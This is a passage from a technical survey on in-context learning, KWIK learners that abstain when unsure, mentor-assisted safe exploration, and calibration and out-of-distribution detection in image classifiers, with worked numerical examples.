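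The argument depends mostly on the assumption that new tasks come from the training mixture. This is reasonable for coins, but it excludes unfamiliar kinds of tasks, where people most want to know how a language model will behave.

### How closely language models follow the rule

A language model's prior for coins comes from what people have written about them. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested initially favoured heads. Telling a model how biased the coin was made little difference. Models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the prompt stated. Showing the models flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

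Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's probability of heads from 75% to 25% halfway through. The models' predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule would require if older flips counted for less. The best-fitting formula multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip. With γ = 0.95, for example, a flip from 50 steps earlier has only 8% of its original weight, and all the flips together never weigh more than 20 new ones. This discounting helps when the coin changes but throws away useful evidence when it doesn't.

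A later test, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), showed seven models 100 coin flips each, one per conversation turn. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. For a coin that has landed heads 75 times in 100, the formula gives 74.5%, so a prediction near 100% is badly overconfident.

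In another task, the models received a user's film ratings and had to infer which of four types of viewer the user was. Larger models identified the type more reliably, but this did not consistently improve their predictions of how the user would rate another film.

*BayesBench* tested versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are well behind the leading models of 2026. Both coin studies also read the probabilities directly from the model's next-token predictions. A model that reasons before it answers could count the heads and apply the formula, so these results may be a poor guide to its answers.

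### Three systems trained to adapt

AdA, a DeepMind agent, applies the approach of RL² in three-dimensional worlds. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA's training environment, XLand 2.0, which generates worlds, goals and "production rules" that turn objects into other objects when they meet. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so in the second trial it can use a rule it discovered in the first.

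XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA's memory is a large Transformer, and a curriculum keeps choosing tasks at the edge of what the agent can do. DeepMind tested AdA on 30 new hand-written tasks, with up to 13 trials at each, and reported that it adapted about as quickly as human players. AdA had already practised in billions of generated worlds, so its speed on a new task shows how good its prior is for XLand, but not how it would manage in a world with different physics.

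Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni applied the same idea to language in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They wanted a network to combine familiar parts in new ways, which critics had long said neural networks did poorly. Each training task had its own invented language. If "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "lug fep" should mean three blue circles. The network read a few examples and had to interpret new phrases. Because the meanings changed in every task, it had to work them out from the examples rather than memorise them.

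After training on about 100,000 of these tasks, a small Transformer gave the intended answer for about 82% of new phrases, compared with about 81% for 25 people on the same test. It also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, partly because its training included typical human errors. The method, which Lake and Baroni call meta-learning for compositionality, still failed on some kinds of generalisation that training had not covered, such as producing outputs longer than any in its training.

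TabPFN, the most practical of the three, makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital's records of patients and outcomes. It works much like the coin network, but with a whole table instead of a sequence of flips. A program generates a random set of causes and effects, uses it to produce a table, and hides some entries in one column. The network reads the complete rows and predicts the hidden entries. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues trained it on about 130 million of these artificial tables. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Nature, 2025), they reported that on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest conventional methods tuned for four hours.

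*TabPFN-2.5* (2025), from the company Prior Labs, raised the intended limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The company reports that the model clearly beat tuned tree-based methods, the usual choice for tables, on a standard benchmark, TabArena. It matched AutoGluon 1.4, a combination of models that includes the previous TabPFN and was tuned for four hours. A version with further training on real tables did better still, which suggests that the artificial tables are a good prior but not a perfect one. *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describe two later versions.

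TabPFN's results are probably the clearest evidence that in-context learning can save data and effort outside the laboratory. But they depend on a program that can generate endless plausible tables, and nobody knows how to write a similar program for medicine or law as a whole.

### Training data that produce the ability, and why it can fade

Ordinary training on labelled pictures doesn't usually produce in-context learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues looked for properties of training data that do produce it. They showed a Transformer sequences of handwritten characters with labels and asked for the label of a final character. The network learned to use the sequence when the data were "bursty", meaning that the final character had often appeared a few times earlier in the sequence. Having many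 different characters, most of them rare, also helped. Natural language has both properties. A surname, for example, may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur 20 times in one.

Variety in the training data matters too. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, trained a Transformer on 30 small image datasets from ten domains, such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. They left out one domain at a time and tested the network on it. The results were comparable to training on one large dataset, and sometimes better. However, the left-out domain was not entirely new to the system, because the part that turned pictures into features had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

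The ability can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues ran experiments like Chan's for much longer. The networks first learned to read labels from the sequence, then gradually stopped doing so, even as their training loss kept falling. Each training character always had the same label, so a network could either copy the label from the sequence or remember it in its weights. Both methods gave the right answer, but with enough training the networks came to rely on memory and could no longer use the sequence to label new characters.

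This explanation suggests that making memorising useless would help. In Lake and Baroni's experiment the words changed meaning in every task, and Genewein and colleagues used a new coin each time, so knowledge stored in the weights could never replace the examples. Singh and colleagues also found that regularisation helped the ability last. Their networks were small, and it isn't clear that the ability also fades in large language models, whose training text always contains new names and subjects.

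### Where in-context learning stops

A prompt can only steer a model towards something its prior allows. Genewein and colleagues took their network trained on coins of every bias and tried to adapt it to a world with just two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose a coin gives six heads and four tails. The 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the 20% coin to produce this result, so the correct probability of heads on the next flip is 13/17, or 0.76. The original network predicts 7/12, or 0.58.

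Showing the network extra flips first can't fix this, because they make it more certain of a single bias, while the new task has two possible biases. Genewein and colleagues also tried soft prompts, which are strings of numbers tuned to steer the network and need not correspond to any real input. These helped but did not produce the best possible predictions, whereas changing the weights could.

Long contexts cause other problems. RL² did worst in its longest game, and language models give less weight to old coin flips even when those flips are still in the input. Agents that learn from a running record of their own actions and rewards can get worse with practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this partly to noisy feedback, since a few lucky or unlucky episodes can mislead an agent about which actions worked. They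 trained a Transformer to predict its future reward as well as its next action, and to add the reward prediction to its record. In one maze task, their measure of instability fell modestly, from 15.8% to 13.2%. Their agent's record has a fixed length, so once it is full, each new step replaces the oldest one.

A model loses everything it learned in a session when the session ends. The training program in RL² deliberately wipes the hidden state, and a language model begins each new conversation with the same weights. Developers can save notes and put them into the next prompt, but the model has to learn from them again. Written notes can also leave out a lot, as suggested by GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 without its hidden reasoning.

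### Learning a task or recognising it

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should count as learning. On one view, the model only uses the examples to work out which of its existing skills to apply. GPT-3's results on addition fit this view. A single worked sum is not enough to learn three-digit addition from, yet it nearly doubled the model's score, presumably by showing what kind of answer was wanted. Sewon Min and colleagues found stronger evidence in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, accuracy on many classification tasks hardly fell. The models must have taken the topic and format from the examples and supplied the rest from memory. Wakayama and Suzuki likewise conclude that tests with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the task.

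But larger models do use the labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed them, so that positive film reviews were marked negative. The change had little effect on small models, while the largest followed the reversed labels even though these contradicted what they had learned in training. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes a harder task, translating into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. With a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its input, the model did about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Almost no Kalamang exists online, so the model can't have learned much of it in training.

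The Bayesian account softens the disagreement, because it treats both cases as choosing among possibilities that the prior allows. If there are four possibilities, "recognising" fairly describes the choice. EMPA chose among more than 10³⁷ theories of a game, and it would be odd to deny that it learned the rules just because it could already express each theory.

Giving a model more examples can test whether it learns from them or only uses them to recognise a task. A model that only recognises tasks should stop improving once it has identified the one it was given. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Shivam Garg and colleagues gave a Transformer examples of a linear function with 20 unknown coefficients, chosen at random each time. Its error kept falling until it had seen about 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 unknowns, and it did nearly as well as the standard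 statistical method. It had learned in training that the function would be linear, but it had to get the coefficients from the examples.

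## KWIK: a learner that must be right or say "I don't know"

A Transformer given five examples of a linear function with 20 unknown coefficients will still predict the next value, although five examples can't determine 20 coefficients. Its training gave it no way to say "I don't know". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced the KWIK framework for learners that must say "I don't know" in such cases.

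### The rules

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, H. Each hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the true rule, and then each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary chooses an input.
2. The learner predicts the output or answers "I don't know".
3. If it makes a prediction that misses the correct output by more than ε, the whole run fails.
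4. If it answers "I don't know", it sees the correct output or a noisy observation of it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a fixed limit, however long the run lasts, because otherwise a learner could succeed by never predicting anything.

KWIK demands much more than calibration. A calibrated forecaster can be wrong on about 30% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence, while a KWIK learner must, with probability 1 − δ, get every prediction it makes right.

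Li and colleagues combined two older frameworks. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner trains on labelled examples and must be accurate on new inputs from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary chooses the inputs, but the learner may make a limited number of mistakes. KWIK takes the demand for accuracy from PAC and the adversary from mistake-bound learning. The adversary matters because an agent's actions affect which inputs it gets next, so they may look nothing like its past ones.

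### Crossing out hypotheses

If H is finite and the observations contain no noise, a simple enumeration algorithm is enough. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit everything it has seen. When an input arrives, it works out what each hypothesis on the list predicts. If the predictions all agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it answers "I don't know", sees the correct output and removes every hypothesis that predicted something else.

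The algorithm never makes a mistake, because it answers only when every hypothesis on the list agrees, and the true hypothesis is always on the list. It says "I don't know" when the hypotheses disagree, in which case at least one is wrong and comes off the list. The list starts with |H| hypotheses and always keeps the true one, so the algorithm can say "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever present, and another is a peacemaker, who prevents it. The owner sees who is in the bar and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. With three patrons, A, B and C, there are three possible instigators and two possible peacemakers for each. That makes six hypotheses and at most five "don't know"s. (The paper gives n(n − 1) for n patrons, which would be six, but its general bound is one lower.)

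Suppose B is the instigator and A the peacemaker:

| Patrons present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Owner's answer | What happens | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 of 6 | No fight | No fight | 6 |
| A | 2 of 6 | Don't know | No fight | 4 |
| A and B | 1 of 4 | Don't know | No fight | 3 |
| A and C | 1 of 3 | Don't know | No fight | 2 |
| B | 1 of 2 | Don't know | Fight | 1 |

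On the first night the owner can answer correctly without knowing who anyone is, because the peacemaker must be there. The worst case with three patrons is four "don't know"s. Any group that leaves the owner unsure at the start splits the hypotheses two against four, so the first "don't know" removes at least two.

### How many flips a coin needs

Noise makes learning slower, because one observation no longer rules out a hypothesis. Suppose the learner has to state a coin's probability of heads to within ε. It answers "I don't know" for T flips and then gives the share of heads it has seen. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its true value, shows that it is enough to have

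T ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.69/0.02 = 184.4, so the learner needs 185 flips. Extra certainty requires far fewer additional flips than extra precision. Reducing δ to 0.005 raises the number only to 300, while reducing ε to 0.01 raises it to 18,445.

The coin-predicting networks in the previous section could answer after every flip because they had a prior about which biases are likely. The KWIK learner has no prior and must wait for 185 flips before it answers, but its bound holds for every coin.

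### Letting ignorance direct exploration

An agent that can identify what it doesn't know can also use this to decide what to try. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent doesn't know the weights. (They are 1, 2 and 0.) All three routes begin with four roads that have features (1, 1, 1) and cost 3 each. They differ only in how they end:

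| Route | Features of the last roads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 12 |
| Middle | (1, 0, 0) | 13 |
| Bottom | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) | 14 |

The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest roads. An ordinary learner might then settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit everything it has seen. With these weights, the learner would predict a cost of 14 for the top route, so the agent would keep taking the middle one and never discover the mistake.

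A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the data. The road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, because its features are (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0). The bottom route must therefore cost 14. But no combination of the features of roads already travelled gives (0, 0, 1), so the learner answers "I don't know" for the road with those features. The agent provisionally assumes that this road is free, tries the top route and finds the cheapest path. With three unknown weights, it can take a worse route at most three times.

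R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies the same idea when actions have uncertain results. It counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation. An action stays "unknown" until the agent has tried it often enough to estimate accurately where it leads. When planning, R-max treats every unknown action as if it earned the highest possible reward.

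If the best plan in this partly imaginary world uses only known actions, it is close to the best plan in the real world, because the unknown actions can't be better than R-max assumes. If it leads to an unknown action, the agent gains an observation it needed. The number of "don't know"s is limited, so the agent can spend only a limited number of steps acting much worse than it could.

That number can still be large. A building with 20 rooms and four doors in each, where every door opens with its own unknown probability, is equivalent to 80 coins. To keep the total chance of failure below 0.05, the estimate for each door can have a failure probability of only 0.05/80. The coin formula then requires 404 tries per door, or 32,320 in all. EMPA needed far fewer actions for a whole video game because its prior let it generalize from one collision to every object of the same kind, whereas R-max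 learns about each door separately.

### What it costs never to be wrong

Suppose a lock opens with exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible codes of n binary digits. A learner watches someone enter codes and predicts whether each will work. If it is allowed one mistake, it can predict "no" every time until it is wrong, which reveals the code. A KWIK learner is allowed no mistakes, so it must answer "I don't know" to every new code until it has seen the one that works. This can take 2ⁿ − 1 such answers, or 1,048,575 for a 20-digit code.

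Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, proposed allowing the learner a few mistakes. In their version, the learner sees the correct answer after every round. Suppose it is allowed one mistake and has a million hypotheses, each of which predicts yes or no. For each input, it counts the hypotheses on each side. If the smaller side has fewer than 1,000, it gives the larger side's answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

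Before the first mistake, each "don't know" removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner can say "don't know" at most 1,000 times. If a prediction turns out to be wrong, the true hypothesis was on the smaller side, and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which needs fewer than 1,000 further "don't know"s. The total is at most 2,000.

With two mistakes allowed, the learner starts with a cutoff of 10,000 and lowers it to 100 after the first mistake. Each of the three stages then needs at most 100 "don't know"s. In general, with k mistakes allowed, it is enough to have

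(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k + 1))

"don't know"s. For a million hypotheses, the bounds are:

| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know"s needed at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

The last row comes from always siding with the majority, so that every mistake removes at least half of the hypotheses.

Sayedi and colleagues relate the problem to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With two eggs, one can skip floors with the first and then check the skipped floors with the second, so 14 drops are enough for a 100-floor building. Adjusting the cutoff the way the puzzle's solution adjusts the gaps between floors reduces the bound for one mistake from 2,000 to about 1,414.

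These bounds do not cover computing time. The algorithm has to check every remaining hypothesis for each input, which is impractical when H is very large. Sayedi and colleagues found faster methods for two kinds of problem. One is like a food allergy, where a meal causes illness if it contains at least one of several unknown ingredients. If a meal has exactly one undecided ingredient and the rest are known to be harmless, the learner answers "I don't know" and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If there are two or more undecided ingredients, the learner predicts illness, and a wrong prediction shows that all of them are harmless. With 20 ingredients, it makes at most ten mistakes, compared with up to 20 for the standard method, which never abstains. If it makes M mistakes, it says "I don't know" at most 20 − 2M times, so it does better than the standard method in the worst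 case whenever a "don't know" is less harmful than a mistake.

### If the truth is not on the list

All of these guarantees assume that H contains the true rule. Suppose the bar has two instigators, A and B, and C is the peacemaker, but the owner assumes there is only one instigator. On the first night A comes alone, the owner answers "I don't know", and there is a fight, so the owner concludes that A is the instigator. The next night A and B come together, the owner again answers "I don't know", and another fight leaves only one hypothesis, with C as the peacemaker. From then on the owner never abstains, and wrongly predicts peace whenever B comes alone. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the learner sees the correct output only after answering "I don't know", so the owner would never discover the mistake.

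Li and colleagues listed this case as an open problem. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives a partial answer for a true rule that differs from some hypothesis in H on at most l inputs. Let d be H's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes the best learner without abstention makes in the worst case. If the learner is allowed at least l + d mistakes, it needs only a finite number of "don't know"s. This doesn't help when every hypothesis in H is wrong on many inputs.

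Nobody has proved a useful KWIK guarantee for large neural networks. One difficulty is the number of hypotheses. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Even if the learner is allowed a million mistakes, the formula above gives a bound of more than 2^15,000 "don't know"s.

Counting the possibilities can exaggerate the problem. The agent choosing between roads had infinitely many possible weights but needed only three observations, because linear algebra shows exactly which outputs the data determine. Noise makes even this case much harder. With d weights, the best bound Li and colleagues give grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, which is ten million for ten weights and ε = 0.1, before constant factors. For a large network, the equivalent test would be whether all the weight settings that fit the training data give the same answer for a new input. Large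 networks are so flexible that some of these settings almost always disagree, so a strict KWIK learner would abstain on nearly everything new. Ordinary training avoids this by picking one setting and using its answer without checking the others. Conformal prediction provides guarantees for any network, but they hold only on average, and only for inputs from the same source as the examples used to set it up.

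### Asking for help when errors are irreversible

R-max assumes that the agent will survive whatever it tries. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, R-max rates them equally, and no other method could tell them apart without more information. A KWIK learner gets its information safely, because it receives the correct answer each time it says "I don't know", but in practice somebody has to supply that answer.

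*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable error, almost as reliably as the mentor does. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe.

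They first prove that asking only rarely is not, in general, enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose situations lie along a line divided into 1,000 short sections, and the right action in one section reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks about only a few sections has to guess in the others. If it is wrong in half of the sections, and a wrong guess has an average 1 in 4,000 chance of being fatal, then over a million steps it takes that risk 500,000 times, and its chance of survival is about e^−125.

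Their positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also requires what they call local generalisation. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, copying it in another may add risk only in proportion to the distance between the two. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It proposes an action, using whichever policies have agreed best with the mentor so far.
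2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The algorithm also asks at random times to check its policies. Learning from the mentor keeps the number of errors low, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each error small. As runs get longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

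An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the result to reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so if the agent ruins its prospects at the first step, all the reward the mentor goes on to collect counts toward the agent's shortfall. The algorithm's average shortfall also approaches zero, but very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and 530,000 when n is 10. The algorithm must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They say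 the algorithm is not ready for practical use, although giving the agent some data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. When it abstains, it earns nothing and, unlike a KWIK learner, learns nothing. When it acts, it earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar situations. Suppose the agent faces 1,000 rounds, all in very unfamiliar situations, where acting either earns 1 each time or loses 999 each time. If it tries once, it could lose 999, and if it never tries, it could miss out on 1,000, so no strategy does well in both cases. When some situations are more familiar, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around them and stops wherever acting proves harmful. The region is larger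 for longer runs. If the situations keep coming from one fixed source, the average loss compared with the best choices approaches zero, though the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reverses R-max's optimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible. After a long run of good rewards, the potential loss from trying something new therefore far outweighs the potential gain. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its best plan has an expected reward of −1 or less. With L = 100, suppose the best plan has a probability p of leading to −100 forever and otherwise earns 0.9 a step. Its expected reward is 0.9(1 − p) − 100p, so the agent hands over control once p reaches about 1.9%.

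The agent also hands over control at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million, to learn from the mentors' strategies. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on almost all steps it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that no event with a sufficiently simple description happens for the first time while the agent is acting on its own. If safe mentors never cause such an event, the agent won't either. The guarantee does not cover harms that take a long description to specify.

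This agent, too, needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, and its ideal form considers so many that no computer could run it. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how accurate a learned substitute would have to be to ask for help at the same times as the ideal agent over a run of limited length. If the substitute's probabilities for whole sequences of events are off by at most b, its estimate of the best plan's value can be off by up to (L + 1)b. With L = 100 and b = 0.01, that is 1.01, so with a threshold of −1 the two agents are certain to make the same decision only if the ideal agent's value is above 0.01 or below −2.01. Raising the substitute's threshold to 0.01 ensures that it asks whenever the ideal agent would, but also makes it ask more often than necessary. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but requires a more accurate predictor.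 With L = 1,000, b would have to be about ten times smaller to keep the same margin.

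## Image classifiers faced with unfamiliar data

Unlike a KWIK learner, an image classifier usually cannot output "I don't know". It divides 100% probability among a fixed list of classes, whatever the picture shows. The probability of the class it chooses serves as its confidence.

Researchers first measured deep learning's overconfidence closely in image classifiers. In 2005, neural networks were typically well calibrated on simple yes-or-no tasks, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer ones were not. The paper compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, an old five-layer design, had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

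The training loss helps explain this. A classifier gives each class a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of a class = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all classes

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. If the first class is correct, the log loss is 0.07. Doubling all three logits raises the first probability to 99.7% and cuts the loss to 0.003 without changing the predicted class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

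When a network misclassifies a new picture, greater confidence increases the loss. For example, if the second class is correct, doubling the logits raises the loss from 3.1 to 6.0. But a large network makes few mistakes on its training pictures, so little in training discourages overconfidence. In one run, Guo and colleagues saw the log loss on new pictures get worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. They also found poorer calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with less weight decay, but did not claim to have proved the cause.

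### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling corrects a network's probabilities by dividing every logit by the same positive number, T, before converting the logits to probabilities. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pictures and doesn't change the network's weights. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 74%, 16% and 10%. Dividing by T keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

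A correction with one adjustable number reduced a ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-out pictures.

Temperature scaling still works on more recent classifiers, but it may now be correcting underconfidence rather than overconfidence. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it on EVA-02, a strong classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and reduced the calibration error from 26.2% to 3.0%. EVA-02 is right about 90% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most about 10 of the original 26 points. The rest must have been underconfidence, which a temperature below 1 corrects. The assumption that every large classifier is overconfident on familiar pictures is therefore out of date.

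Temperature scaling can leave a network overconfident about unfamiliar pictures. Suppose a network correctly classified 74% of held-out pictures with logits of 4, 1 and 0, so the developer set the temperature, T, to 2 to give them 74% confidence. A foggy photograph with the same logits also gets 74% confidence, even if the network is right about such photographs only half the time. This happens because T is the same for every picture, whether or not it resembles the training data. If the object belongs to none of the three classes, any answer the network gives is wrong, but raising T can't bring its confidence below 33%.

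### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common kind of network can become more confident as its inputs get farther from the training data. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits change linearly with the input.

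As an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others keeps growing. If there are two classes and the gap between their logits equals α, the confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches each confidence level. The proof requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes, which is almost always true of a trained network.

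The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and trucks, averaged 95% confidence on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers. They also amplified random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. The network remained more than 95% confident on nearly all of these pictures.

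They then trained a network to give every class the same probability when shown noise. Its average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, and its accuracy on familiar pictures did not fall. But its average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show different things. Training on noise evidently taught the network little about unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

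### Calibration as pictures get worse

A picture can also become unfamiliar gradually. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, kept the classes the same but corrupted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

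| Expected calibration error on corrupted pictures | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Errors grew with the strength of the corruption. In a quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests, the error after temperature scaling was 18% or more, while Guo and colleagues had brought it below 1% on clean pictures from the same collection. Ensembles did best on images, but not on every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues tested predictions of ad clicks after randomly replacing some of the input categories. The median error was 9.7% for the ordinary network, 10.0% for the ensemble and 11.3% with temperature scaling, though the ensemble was better at telling clicks from non-clicks.

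### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ensembles, discussed earlier as a way to train with less data, are also useful here because disagreement among their members can separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. More data would remove only the epistemic kind.

The coin predictor described earlier gives heads a probability of 50% both before it sees any flips and after it sees 50 heads in 100 flips. Before any flips, its uncertainty is largely epistemic, because the coin could have any bias and more flips would reveal it. After 100 flips, it has a good estimate of the bias, and its uncertainty comes almost entirely from the randomness of the next flip. Someone who had watched the coin a million times would be just as unsure about that flip. Only epistemic uncertainty means that a system hasn't learned enough about the case it faces.

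A single classifier can give the same probabilities in both situations. It may divide them equally between 1 and 7 because a handwritten digit is smudged, or because the picture is unlike anything it trained on. Suppose ten networks look at each picture. For the smudged digit, all ten give 50% to each class. For the strange picture, five give 99% to one class and five give 99% to the other. The average is 50% both times, but the disagreement is very different:

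disagreement = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the members

An even split has an uncertainty of one bit, and a 99% to 1% split has 0.08 bits. The disagreement is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the smudged digit and 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the strange picture.

The ensemble method assumes that the networks will disagree wherever the training data leave the answer open. But the networks usually differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, so they can all make the same mistake. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions they made with at least 90% confidence were right.

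Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, so the extra computation needed is moderate. That computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a single network with twice as many filters in each layer was no better calibrated on heavily corrupted pictures than the original.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Another response is to add a detector that gives each picture a familiarity score and rejects those that score too low. The score can be the classifier's confidence, or it can measure how close the picture's features are to those of the training pictures. Distance-based detectors assume that an unfamiliar object will have unusual features, although the network learned its features only to tell the familiar classes apart.

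Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is often false to assume a network's features will separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector achieved an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

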